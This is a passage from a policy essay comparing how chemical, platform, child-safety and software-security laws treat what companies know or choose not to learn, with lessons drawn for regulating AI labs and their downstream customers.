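For chemicals already in production, TSCA imposes a reporting duty that depends almost entirely on what a company knows. Under section 8(e), a company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical presents a substantial risk must tell EPA immediately. EPA's guidance extends the duty to information a prudent company would have, but not to the results of tests nobody has run.

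By 1991 EPA suspected that companies were holding many studies they should have reported, and it offered them a deal. Companies that joined EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* searched their own files and handed over what they found. They paid $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. Outside the program, the law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per day for each violation. More than 120 companies signed up, and EPA received more than 10,000 studies and reports.

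The companies had done research, testing chemicals to protect workers, develop products or satisfy foreign regulators, and they had kept the results. Section 8(e) had left them to judge whether a result was serious enough to report, and they had obvious reasons to decide that it wasn't.

But the total probably overstates how much dangerous information companies had withheld. A company that submitted only animal studies reached the penalty cap at its 167th, and every later one was free. A company with a thousand old studies therefore paid an average of $1,000 for each. If a company left out a study that EPA later found, it could face the ordinary penalties, so a cautious lawyer would have told it to send everything, including studies that showed little or no risk.

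The cap made it cheap to disclose old studies but gave companies no added reason to start new ones. A company that had never tested a chemical owed nothing, because it had no studies to find in its files.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

PFOA, or perfluorooctanoic acid, is a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers there, and in at least one case the chemical had passed to the fetus. Later in the 1980s DuPont found PFOA in local drinking water. EPA got much of this information from a lawyer for residents who were suing DuPont, and it brought its own case against the company in 2004.

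EPA and DuPont settled in December 2005, according to Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*. DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million, then the largest EPA had obtained in an administrative case, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The settlement covered eight alleged violations. EPA had started with four and added the others after obtaining more information about PFOA, according to its enforcement record in AI Analytics' *E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Company (DuPont)*. DuPont admitted no liability. Its spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

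DuPont was penalized for concealing its findings and could have avoided the penalty by reporting them in 1981. It also could not have broken section 8(e) by withholding blood results if it had never tested its workers' blood.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA* reports that DuPont had set aside $108 million for the residents' lawsuit, and that medical monitoring of the residents could cost it up to $235 million. That upper figure is about fourteen times the whole settlement with EPA. A company comparing these sums in advance might well have risked the penalty to keep its findings from potential plaintiffs. DuPont's internal records did help the residents, as one would expect from Wagner's penalty for knowledge.

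The lawsuit also led to research that no regulator had ordered. DuPont agreed to pay for independent epidemiologists to study the people exposed, and in 2012 the epidemiologists reported probable links between PFOA and six diseases. In 2017, more than 35 years after the blood tests, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had created from part of its business, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 personal injury claims.

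### One solvent under REACH

The EU's rule has the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. The registration must include data on the substance's properties, and the amount required rises at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. For the most demanding animal tests, the company has to submit a proposal and get ECHA's approval before testing. So a substance can be on sale before all its tests are done, but the company has to explain any missing data.

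Suppose a manufacturer makes 200 tonnes a year of a hazardous solvent. An adhesives company mixes it into glue, and a furniture factory uses the glue. The manufacturer registers the solvent, assesses its risks from production to disposal, and writes exposure scenarios, which describe how people can use it safely. One might cover applying glue with a brush for up to four hours a day in a room with a specified level of ventilation. The manufacturer attaches the relevant scenarios to the solvent's safety data sheet, a standard document about its hazards, and gives it to the adhesives company. The adhesives company passes on what the factory needs to know.

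The factory wants to spray the glue instead, which would put much more solvent into the air. Under REACH, it has the right to tell its supplier, the adhesives company, about this use in writing, and it must give enough detail for an assessment. The adhesives company can do the assessment itself or pass the request up to the manufacturer. If spraying can be made safe, the manufacturer adds a scenario for it, with stronger ventilation or masks. If the manufacturer can't support the use on health or environmental grounds, it must explain why in writing to both ECHA and the customer. The safety data sheet then lists spraying as a use the supplier advises against.

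The factory can still spray the glue after that, unless another rule forbids it, but it generally has to prepare its own safety assessment and report the use to ECHA. Users of less than a tonne a year don't need the full assessment. The factory can also choose to do its own assessment from the start if it wants to keep its production methods secret from its supplier.

Suppose the factory's doctor notices that several sprayers have lost feeling in their fingers. REACH requires each company to pass new information about hazards to its supplier, whether or not the supplier had approved the use. The factory tells the adhesives company, which tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer must update its registration and send a new safety data sheet to everyone it has supplied in the past year. Other factories then learn about the danger found at this one.

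This arrangement is much better than TSCA's at getting information shared. A manufacturer can't stay ignorant of spraying just by not asking about it, because any customer can report the use in writing. The manufacturer must also update its registration to cover risks it could reasonably be expected to have become aware of, a form of constructive knowledge.

REACH is weakest at the bottom of the supply chain. A factory has the right to tell its supplier how it uses a chemical, and it may keep quiet if it expects the supplier to reject that use. It must then do its own assessment, but an inspector would have to visit to discover that it hadn't. The factory also has to report to its supplier only the hazards it knows about, so a factory that never examines its workers may have nothing to report.

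### How good the data are

Registration doesn't guarantee that companies do the tests properly. When a dossier arrives, ECHA first checks that it is complete. It assesses the adequacy of the contents in a separate compliance check, often years later, while the substance is on sale.

In 2016 ECHA carried out 183 of those checks and asked for missing information in 168 cases, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). Food Packaging Forum reports that ECHA evaluated 1,952 registrations between 2008 and early 2018 and found important safety information missing in the vast majority. The gaps mostly concerned harm to unborn children, damage to genes, effects on reproduction, and long-term toxicity to aquatic life. These effects are slow or expensive to test for, and bad results would matter commercially.

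National Law Review notes that ECHA's 2024 checks concentrated on registrations that might have gaps, so the failure rate for all registrations is presumably lower. It is probably still high, though. A study by two German government agencies, which Food Packaging Forum also describes, found that only 31% of the chemicals produced in the largest quantities had compliant registrations.

Companies usually supply the data once ECHA insists. Over more than ten years of evaluations, 1,235 of 1,442 completed cases (86%) ended with compliant information, according to an ECHA presentation. The latest results are worse. In 2025 ECHA judged 70% of 241 replies sufficient and urged national authorities to take enforcement action on the rest, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026).

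ECHA has also evaluated only a minority of dossiers. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* reports that since 2009 it has evaluated 16,100 dossiers for 2,380 substances, or 23.5% of all the dossiers companies have submitted. A company with a poor dossier could reasonably expect to sell its product for years before anyone objected. Small importers may not register at all. Inspectors found that 32% of imported mixtures broke the registration rules, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*.

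ECHA can nevertheless demand a missing test that REACH requires, without first proving that the chemical is dangerous. EPA lacked this power under the original TSCA, which allowed files with no toxicity tests.

### What an importer of PFAS has to find out

The United States has also tried a standard between requiring companies to report only what they know and requiring them to run tests. It applies to per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), the large family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA. In 2019 Congress told EPA to collect data from every company that had manufactured or imported PFAS since 2011. The resulting 2023 rule requires companies to report what is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" them. According to Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2023), this includes all the information a company has, plus what a reasonable person in its position might be expected to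 have or know.

The standard requires companies to do some searching but no new research. A company that imports raincoats, for example, doesn't have to send one to a laboratory, and if it can't find an answer, it can say so on the form. For health and environmental effects, EPA (2023) limited the duty to information in a company's possession or control, so companies don't have to search the published literature.

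Lawyers and trade groups disagree about how far an importer has to look beyond its own files. Sidley thinks importers have a reasonable duty to inquire whether their products contain PFAS. The National Association of Home Builders advises members in *EPA TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule* that they "likely" don't have to ask their suppliers. The supplier is often the only company that knows, so an importer that doesn't ask may truthfully have nothing to report.

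When EPA wrote the 2023 rule, it assumed that 90% of the small importers who searched their records for PFAS in finished products would have nothing to report. Its 2025 proposal, *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Data Reporting and Recordkeeping*, cited that estimate as a reason to exempt imported products altogether. The proposal would also exempt anything containing less than 0.1% PFAS, along with several other categories. EPA estimated that the changes would save industry between $786 million and $843 million.

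The 0.1% figure comes partly from Europe. REACH requires suppliers to tell business customers when a product contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance of particular concern, but ECHA only began adding certain groups of PFAS to the list in 2019. EPA therefore argued that American importers usually had no way of knowing about smaller amounts, or about most PFAS in earlier years. This is a fair argument about old records, since a company can't now obtain answers it should have asked for in 2012. It would be troubling as a general principle, because the less suppliers told their customers, the stronger the case for excusing those customers would be. EPA expects the original manufacturers of PFAS to provide the missing information by reporting which products their chemicals go into, but a foreign manufacturer that sells only to foreign factories doesn't report to EPA.

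No company had submitted data under the rule by the time of the proposal, because EPA had postponed the start twice, mainly over problems with its reporting software. EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026) delayed it a third time, to January 31, 2027, or 60 days after the revised rule takes effect, whichever comes first. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a resolution to undo that delay by a vote of 48–50 (Borst, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, 2026). The "reasonably ascertainable" standard had not changed as of May, according to *EPA Further Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting Period* (2026), a review of the rule by the law firm Clifford Chance. On December 3 the consultancy Sagentia Regulatory (2026) still expected reporting to open in early 2027.

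### From chemicals to models

Because a chemical stays the same, DuPont's 1981 blood tests are still evidence about PFOA, and a laboratory in Japan can repeat a German test on the same substance. Laboratories in many countries also follow the same test guidelines, so ECHA can check a dossier against a list of tests and see what is missing. AI models have no equivalent list that everyone accepts. If a law required an AI lab to submit safety data without specifying the tests, the lab could choose tests that it expected its model to pass.

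A lab may also update a model several times a year, and a downstream developer can alter the model's behaviour with new instructions, extra training or a connection to other software. The adhesives company can often work out the hazards of its glue from the hazards and proportions of the ingredients, but the company that makes the clinical notes tool can't calculate from the lab's test results how often its product will invent a dose. It has to test the finished tool, and do so again when the lab changes the model.

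Checks as slow as REACH's would be a much bigger problem for AI than for chemicals. ECHA can examine a solvent's dossier eight years late and still protect future users, but after eight years hardly anyone would still be using an AI model. A duty to investigate would therefore need a regulator with enough staff to check a lab's tests before the model's release or very soon afterwards.

The two-way flow of information transfers to AI more easily. A hospital that starts using draft notes to decide which patients to call back first could describe that use in a sentence, without revealing any patient's record. The notes company could pass the description to the lab, which would have to assess the use or explain in writing why it advised against it. Privacy is therefore a poor reason for a lab not to know that hospitals rank patients with its model, even though it is a good reason not to read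 medical conversations.

The PFAS rule suggests that such a system has to start with disclosure by the lab. What a hospital can reasonably ascertain about a model depends on what the lab has to tell its customers, just as an importer's knowledge of a raincoat depends on what the factory has to disclose. If the lab has no duty to pass on its test results, a hospital can ask the right questions and still have nothing to report.

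## Online platforms and liability for what they know

A chemical company may know little about its product until it pays for tests, but an online platform already holds whatever its users post and can learn a great deal by reviewing it. Since the early 1990s, courts and legislatures have applied several rules that made this review legally risky for platforms, and have later tried to remove that risk with other rules.

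### The service that looked and the service that didn't

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the makers of a newsletter sued the online service CompuServe, saying that a rival daily newsletter it carried, Rumorville, had defamed them. Rumorville's publisher put each issue online without CompuServe seeing it first. A federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know about the defamation. CompuServe had no reason to know, so it won.

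Prodigy, a rival service, moderated posts more closely and lost its case. An anonymous user of its finance bulletin board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families, used software to screen posts for offensive words, and appointed "board leaders" to enforce its rules. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and so responsible for users' posts whether or not it knew about them. Prodigy received about 60,000 posts a day and couldn't read them all. Together, the two rulings gave services a legal reason to stop moderating.

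Congress reversed that result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under its central sentence, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI and Liability*, no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Another provision protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. A year later, in *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a service even after a victim complains. The court reasoned that if complaints created liability, a service would have a reason not to investigate its own content, because doing so would produce more evidence against it.

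Section 230 therefore removed the penalty for reviewing users' posts, but it also left platforms with no liability if they never did so. In the terms of the earlier worked example, a platform's share of the harm is close to zero either way, apart from the customers and advertisers it might lose.

### Copyright and the particular clip

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, where Congress kept liability dependent on knowledge. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a company that hosts users' files has a "safe harbour" from damages if it meets conditions that Ochoa (2026) sets out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. The host must not actually know that material on its system infringes copyright, or be aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, known as "red flag" knowledge. Once it has either kind of knowledge, or receives a proper notice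 from the copyright owner, it must remove the material promptly. Under the statute, a host doesn't have to monitor its service or look for infringement.

The media company Viacom tested these conditions by suing YouTube in 2007. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75–80% of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that general awareness of this kind wasn't enough to remove YouTube's protection. Actual knowledge and red-flag knowledge both had to concern specific clips, because otherwise a host would have to search for infringing ones. Actual knowledge depends on what the host believed about a clip, while red-flag knowledge depends on whether the facts it knew would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The court also allowed Viacom to argue that YouTube had been wilfully blind to specific infringing clips. But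 Viacom couldn't show which clips YouTube's staff had known about, and YouTube won again in the lower court in 2013.

Under this rule, a host can safely study its traffic in bulk, but if an employee opens a video and recognises a television episode, the host must remove it. An AI lab under a similar rule would have good reason to read statistical summaries of its customers' conversations and avoid reading the conversations themselves. Yet YouTube did more than the law required. Months after Viacom sued, it introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners and lets the owners block a matching video or take its advertising revenue. The threat of litigation and a way to share revenue evidently gave YouTube enough reason to check uploads for copyrighted material.

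The Supreme Court has since made knowledge matter much less. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music. According to Ochoa, Cox gave subscribers up to thirteen warnings or other sanctions. It cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so continuing to serve a customer it knows is infringing isn't enough.

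Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but said the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). They warned that internet providers now face no realistic risk of such liability, whatever they know about their users, and so have little need for the safe harbour.

Cox can now read every notice it receives without increasing its liability, so it gains little from ignorance. It also has much less reason to act on the notices. Ochoa objects that the Court treated a continuing service like a product. The maker of a video recorder can't tell which buyers will copy films illegally, but an internet provider can stop serving a customer once it learns of the infringement. Similarly, a lab that sells access to its model through an API can cut off a customer, while a developer that has published open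 weights can't. But the ruling concerns copyright and doesn't decide what an AI lab owes someone injured by its customer.

### Europe's exemption for hosts

The European Union has had a similar exemption since its E-Commerce Directive of 2000. A host isn't liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly when it finds out. National governments can't impose a general duty to monitor. The directive had no equivalent to Section 230's protection for moderation, and platforms worried that checking the content they hosted would expose them to liability. The EU's highest court gave them some reason for concern in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) by saying that a host could acquire the relevant awareness through its own investigations.

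The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the exemption but makes it harder for hosts to stay ignorant. Hosts must give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report counts as actual knowledge, even if the host leaves it unread, when it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

The DSA also provides that a host doesn't lose the exemption solely because it searches for illegal content diligently and in good faith. This protects hosts less than Section 230 does, because whatever a host finds can still count as knowledge, so it has to remove illegal items or risk liability for them. But unlike Prodigy, it isn't automatically responsible for everything its search missed.

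Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU also have a duty to investigate. They must assess how their services might spread illegal content, harm children, distort elections or create other dangers, both every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must reduce the risks they find, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. YouTube's internal estimate that 75–80% of its streams contained copyrighted material did not by itself make it liable under American copyright law, but an estimate like that would be hard to leave out of an EU risk assessment.

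But the platform writes the assessment itself and can choose measurements that make it look good, so the data access rules are an important check. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Reporting child abuse images without looking for them

American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, but it doesn't require them to scan for it, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains in its study of 15 technology firms' disclosures. The reports go to a clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Congress has a constitutional reason not to require searches. If it ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and defendants could argue that the searches needed a warrant.

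Companies have responded very differently. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year. Just over 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to send reports sent any, and five companies sent over 75% of the total. NCMEC also offers companies a list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, for recognising known abuse images automatically. By the end of 2025, 78 companies were using it.

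*West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple* compares Apple's 267 reports in 2023 with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. These numbers don't measure how much abuse material each company stores. Fox News notes in *West Virginia sues Apple, accuses tech giant of letting iCloud become hub* that Meta runs enormous social networks. The same image may circulate there many times, and fewer than half of the images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Google is a better comparison because, like Apple, it stores people's private files, although it also runs YouTube. Even so, the type of service seems unlikely to explain why Google sent more than 5,000 times as many reports as Apple.

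Encryption explains some of the difference. If only the user holds the key to a file, Apple can't scan it on its servers. But according to iDrop News' *West Virginia Sues Apple, Alleging iCloud is a ‘Safe Haven’ for CSAM*, Apple scanned only iCloud Mail even before it offered such encryption for most stored data, and the encryption is still optional. In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on a user's device before uploading them, but it dropped the plan after privacy advocates warned that governments could use it to look for other things.

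The privacy argument is strong. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that forced scanning would create a dangerous opening for hostile governments and other attackers. Strategic ignorance may also have played a part. In a 2020 message quoted by iDrop News, Apple's anti-fraud chief wrote that the company had "chosen to not know in enough places where we really cannot say". But he was describing the effect of putting privacy first, and the message doesn't show that Apple did so to avoid having to report.

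On July 13, 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit against Apple by child abuse victims whose images people had shared through iCloud. She held that Section 230 protected Apple even if it knew in general that people used iCloud to share such images. She also found that Apple hadn't broken its duty to report the images, because it hadn't identified them. She was plainly unhappy with the outcome and wrote that if lawmakers want companies to look for such images, they must require it. West Virginia's case against Apple was still going in July, according to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit*.

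A broader reporting duty seems to bring out information that companies already have. In 2024 Congress extended their reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Trafficking reports rose by 323% the next year, an increase NCMEC attributes to the law, and enticement reports rose by 158%. The companies had probably seen much of this activity before, just as chemical companies had thousands of unreported studies in their files when EPA offered them a deal.

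Some companies also search for abuse images where no law requires it. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 after detecting possible abuse images in AI training data. NCMEC found that these reports contained no information that could help police find an offender or a victim. The search may still have kept the images out of a model, but the number of reports can be a poor measure of their value.

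### How old is the user?

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to any other service that actually knows a user is under 13. A service for the general public could therefore avoid most of the duty by not asking users' ages or by accepting whatever date of birth they typed in.

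Most large platforms banned younger children in their terms of use, though their other records often showed that children were using them. YouTube promoted itself to the toy companies Mattel and Hasbro as a leading way to reach children, yet told an advertising firm that it had no users under 13. Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case. In 2023, American states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram in about four years and had closed only a fraction of the accounts. A federal lawsuit in 2024 alleged that TikTok let children avoid its age question by signing in through another company's service, and that its reviewers spent five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child. Meta and TikTok dispute the allegations.

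The law could also punish a service for checking users' ages, because a company that asked for a face scan might collect a child's personal data without consent. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, said it wouldn't bring cases over data that companies collect only to check age, if they meet certain conditions.

The Commission revised its children's privacy rule in 2025 but kept the actual knowledge standard. A bill that the Senate passed in 2024 would have added knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", but the House never voted on it. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, goes further by requiring a phone's operating system to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account. App developers must request the resulting age bracket, and the law treats them as having actual knowledge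 of it once they receive it. A developer that follows the law can't claim ignorance, though the system depends on someone entering the right age.

### Meta's research on children

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees accused the company of suppressing research on the dangers of its virtual reality products for children. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies to "establish plausible deniability". They said this began after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021, the year former employee Frances Haugen released internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

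Two of the researchers testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) accused Meta of manipulating research to hide dangers to users. *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) drew on her four years at the company, where she led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. If the allegations are true, Meta tried to control what later studies could show because its own studies had become evidence against it, which closely fits Wagner's penalty for knowledge.

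Meta denied this. It said the accusers had stitched together a few examples to fit a false story, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety. In one disputed episode, a teenager in Germany told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the recording deleted. Meta replied that privacy rules require companies to delete information from children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's consent.

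Such rules do exist, so a deletion could both protect a child's privacy and keep the company ignorant. The number of approved studies is also inconclusive, because lawyers could have removed the most awkward questions before approving all 180. The best evidence would be the original proposals alongside the versions that lawyers approved. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, senators asked Meta for its research, its communications and the policies governing them.

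### When the platform writes the answer

A platform can often say that it didn't know what a user had posted, but that defence is weaker when its own software wrote the text. In January 2026, Google searches for a German publisher's name and a word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, an AI-generated summary shown among the search results. The summary gave the answer "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and linked it to companies involved in subscription traps, a connection found in none of the cited sources. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publisher's lawyer complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process the emailed complaint and referred the lawyer to an online form. A similar summary was still appearing on February 10.

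On May 28, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that the summaries were Google's own content and that the DSA's exemptions for hosts and search engines didn't apply. German courts had previously held search engines liable for other people's pages only after notice of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The Munich court reasoned that Google's AI had composed a new statement in its own words. Victims couldn't sue the cited websites, because those sites had never made the false claims. The court also noted that Google could check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone.

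A host can escape liability by showing that it didn't know about a particular item. In Germany, a speaker generally can't use that defense against an injunction, because courts can forbid a false and damaging statement even if nobody was at fault. If an AI summary counts as Google's own statement, Google gets no protection from leaving it unchecked, and checking it may prevent the next lawsuit. No one could read every summary before publication, but Google can test how often they are wrong. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them.

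The ruling may not last, because it grants only a preliminary injunction and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The Munich judges also left open whether a duty to check only after a complaint might be enough, since the publisher had complained. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability for AI output, but The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes a June decision with the opposite conclusion. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) notes that the two cases had different facts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may resolve the disagreement in an appeal from a separate case in Hamm.

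The Munich court held Google responsible partly because Google had both introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. With the clinical notes tool, the notes company introduced the product and the lab controls the model, so the court's reasoning doesn't settle which of them counts as the speaker. Schneier thinks an AI agent should count as the agent of whoever deploys it. He cites a 2024 Canadian decision that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false promise of a discount. If courts apply that approach throughout the value chain, the hospital or the notes company could lose the defence of not knowing, while the lab, which can test the model most easily, would keep it.

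## Software suppliers and the flaws in their components

Software companies depended on long chains of suppliers decades before AI labs did. A firm that sells a scheduling program to hospitals writes only part of it. The rest consists of components, which are pieces of ready-made code that other people maintain for common jobs such as encrypting passwords. Components often contain further components, so the firm may be selling code by people it has never heard of. Much of that code is open source, which means anyone can read, use and change it for free.

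Software licences have long left the cost of flaws with the user. The Apache licence, which covers many free components, supplies the code "as is" and without warranties. Paid licences often cap damages at the price of the software. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a bug in Timberline's bidding software caused Mortenson, a construction company, to bid $1.95 million too low for work at a Seattle hospital. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some customers who had encountered it. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's damages to the licence fee. In the earlier worked example, a supplier with such a licence bears a very small share of the harm, so it has little reason to look for flaws before customers complain.

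### Log4j

Log4j is a free software component that records events in a program, such as logins and errors. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let it look up data elsewhere while writing a record. The feature had a flaw that went unnoticed for eight years. If an attacker typed a specially written line of text into, say, a login box, and the program recorded it, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it.

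On November 24, 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. The flaw became public before the foundation had released a fix, and the foundation rushed one out on December 10. Within days, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

Before companies could install the fix, they had to find out whether they were using Log4j. Many couldn't tell where the code was in their own systems, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents. Apache couldn't warn them individually because, like most open-source projects, it doesn't know who uses its software. Log4j flaws affected more than 35,000 packages, over 8% of the main public store of Java components, according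 to ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Board found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, though it noted that many organisations don't collect data on them.

Most of this ignorance doesn't look strategic. Knowing that a product contained Log4j brought no special legal duty before the flaw became public. But an inventory of components costs money to maintain and is useful mainly in an emergency, and under the licences, customers bore much of the cost of that emergency. The Board concluded that a security expert could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j didn't have the resources for a security review. The companies that made money from products containing Log4j could easily have paid for one, but each would have been paying to protect all the others.

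### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes the companies that sell finished products responsible for looking for flaws in the components. It covers most software and devices that connect to a network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Companies that break its main rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some duties apply regardless of what the company knows, while others begin only when it learns of a problem.

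| Duty of the maker | What starts it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the product's security risks | Selling the product | December 2027 |
| Exercise due diligence on components | Using them in the product | December 2027 |
| List components and test security regularly | Selling the product | December 2027 |
| Sell without known exploitable vulnerabilities | Knowledge of the flaw | December 2027 |
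| Report a component's flaw to its maintainer | Finding the flaw | December 2027 |
| Correct or recall a product that breaks the rules | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that it does | December 2027 |
| Report an actively exploited flaw within 24 hours | Becoming aware of the exploitation | September 2026 |

On its own, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would give makers a reason not to look for flaws. The Act doesn't define "known", but a draft of the Commission's guidance counted a flaw as known once it appeared in relevant public databases, according to the compliance site Sorena. Under that definition, makers couldn't plead ignorance of published flaws. For unpublished flaws, the Act relies on regular testing throughout the product's support period, usually at least five years. The final guidance, which isn't binding, says makers must check whether new threats call for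 new tests, not just repeat the old ones, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The duty to check components is looser. A maker can look for the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, check that the component gets regular security updates, search public databases for flaws, or run its own tests. For a low-risk component, one of these may be enough, so a maker could do its due diligence without testing the component.

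If the maker finds a flaw in a component, it must fix its own product, tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. It doesn't have to report a flaw that the maintainer already knows about, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. These duties mean one company's test can protect everyone who uses the component, but each company may be tempted to wait for another to run it.

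### Twenty-four hours from becoming aware

Since September 11, 2026, a maker that becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), a maker is aware once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting the flaw. These deadlines don't apply to a flaw that the maker knows about but nobody has exploited.

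This duty covers only what a maker knows, and for the duty's first fifteen months the Act doesn't require makers to look for problems. The testing rules don't apply until December 2027, and the Commission says the Act doesn't require any specific monitoring channels, according to Sorena. Older products will stay in this position even then, because the reporting duty covers products already on sale and continues after the maker stops supporting them, whereas the duty to test ends with support. The maker of an old router, for example, must report attacks it hears about but doesn't have to look for them.

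Makers may still find it difficult to stay unaware. According to Orrick, the guidance interprets "becoming aware" in line with the EU's data breach guidelines, under which a company should start investigating as soon as possible after it hears of a potential breach. A maker therefore can't safely leave a warning unread for a month. If a researcher or customer reports an exploited flaw to a national response team rather than to the maker, the team must tell the maker.

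The Act also provides that the "mere act of notification" doesn't increase a company's liability. This removes only part of what Wagner called the penalty for knowledge, because it doesn't stop a customer from using the facts in a report as evidence that the product was defective. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a maker can be liable without fault for damage caused by missing security updates.

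### Lighter duties for open source

The Act imposes much lighter duties on organisations such as the Apache Software Foundation, which it calls open-source software stewards. A steward gives sustained support to free software that companies use commercially. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report actively exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It doesn't have to do the risk assessments and regular tests that the Act requires of makers, and the authorities can't fine it. Volunteers who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

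This division is sensible for Log4j, because the companies selling products have money that the volunteers lack. It leaves many companies examining the same component, though the Act allows for voluntary security attestations that they could share. An AI lab, however, is far richer than most of the firms that build on its model and can test the model more thoroughly, so copying the Act's division would put the heaviest duty on the companies least able to carry it out.

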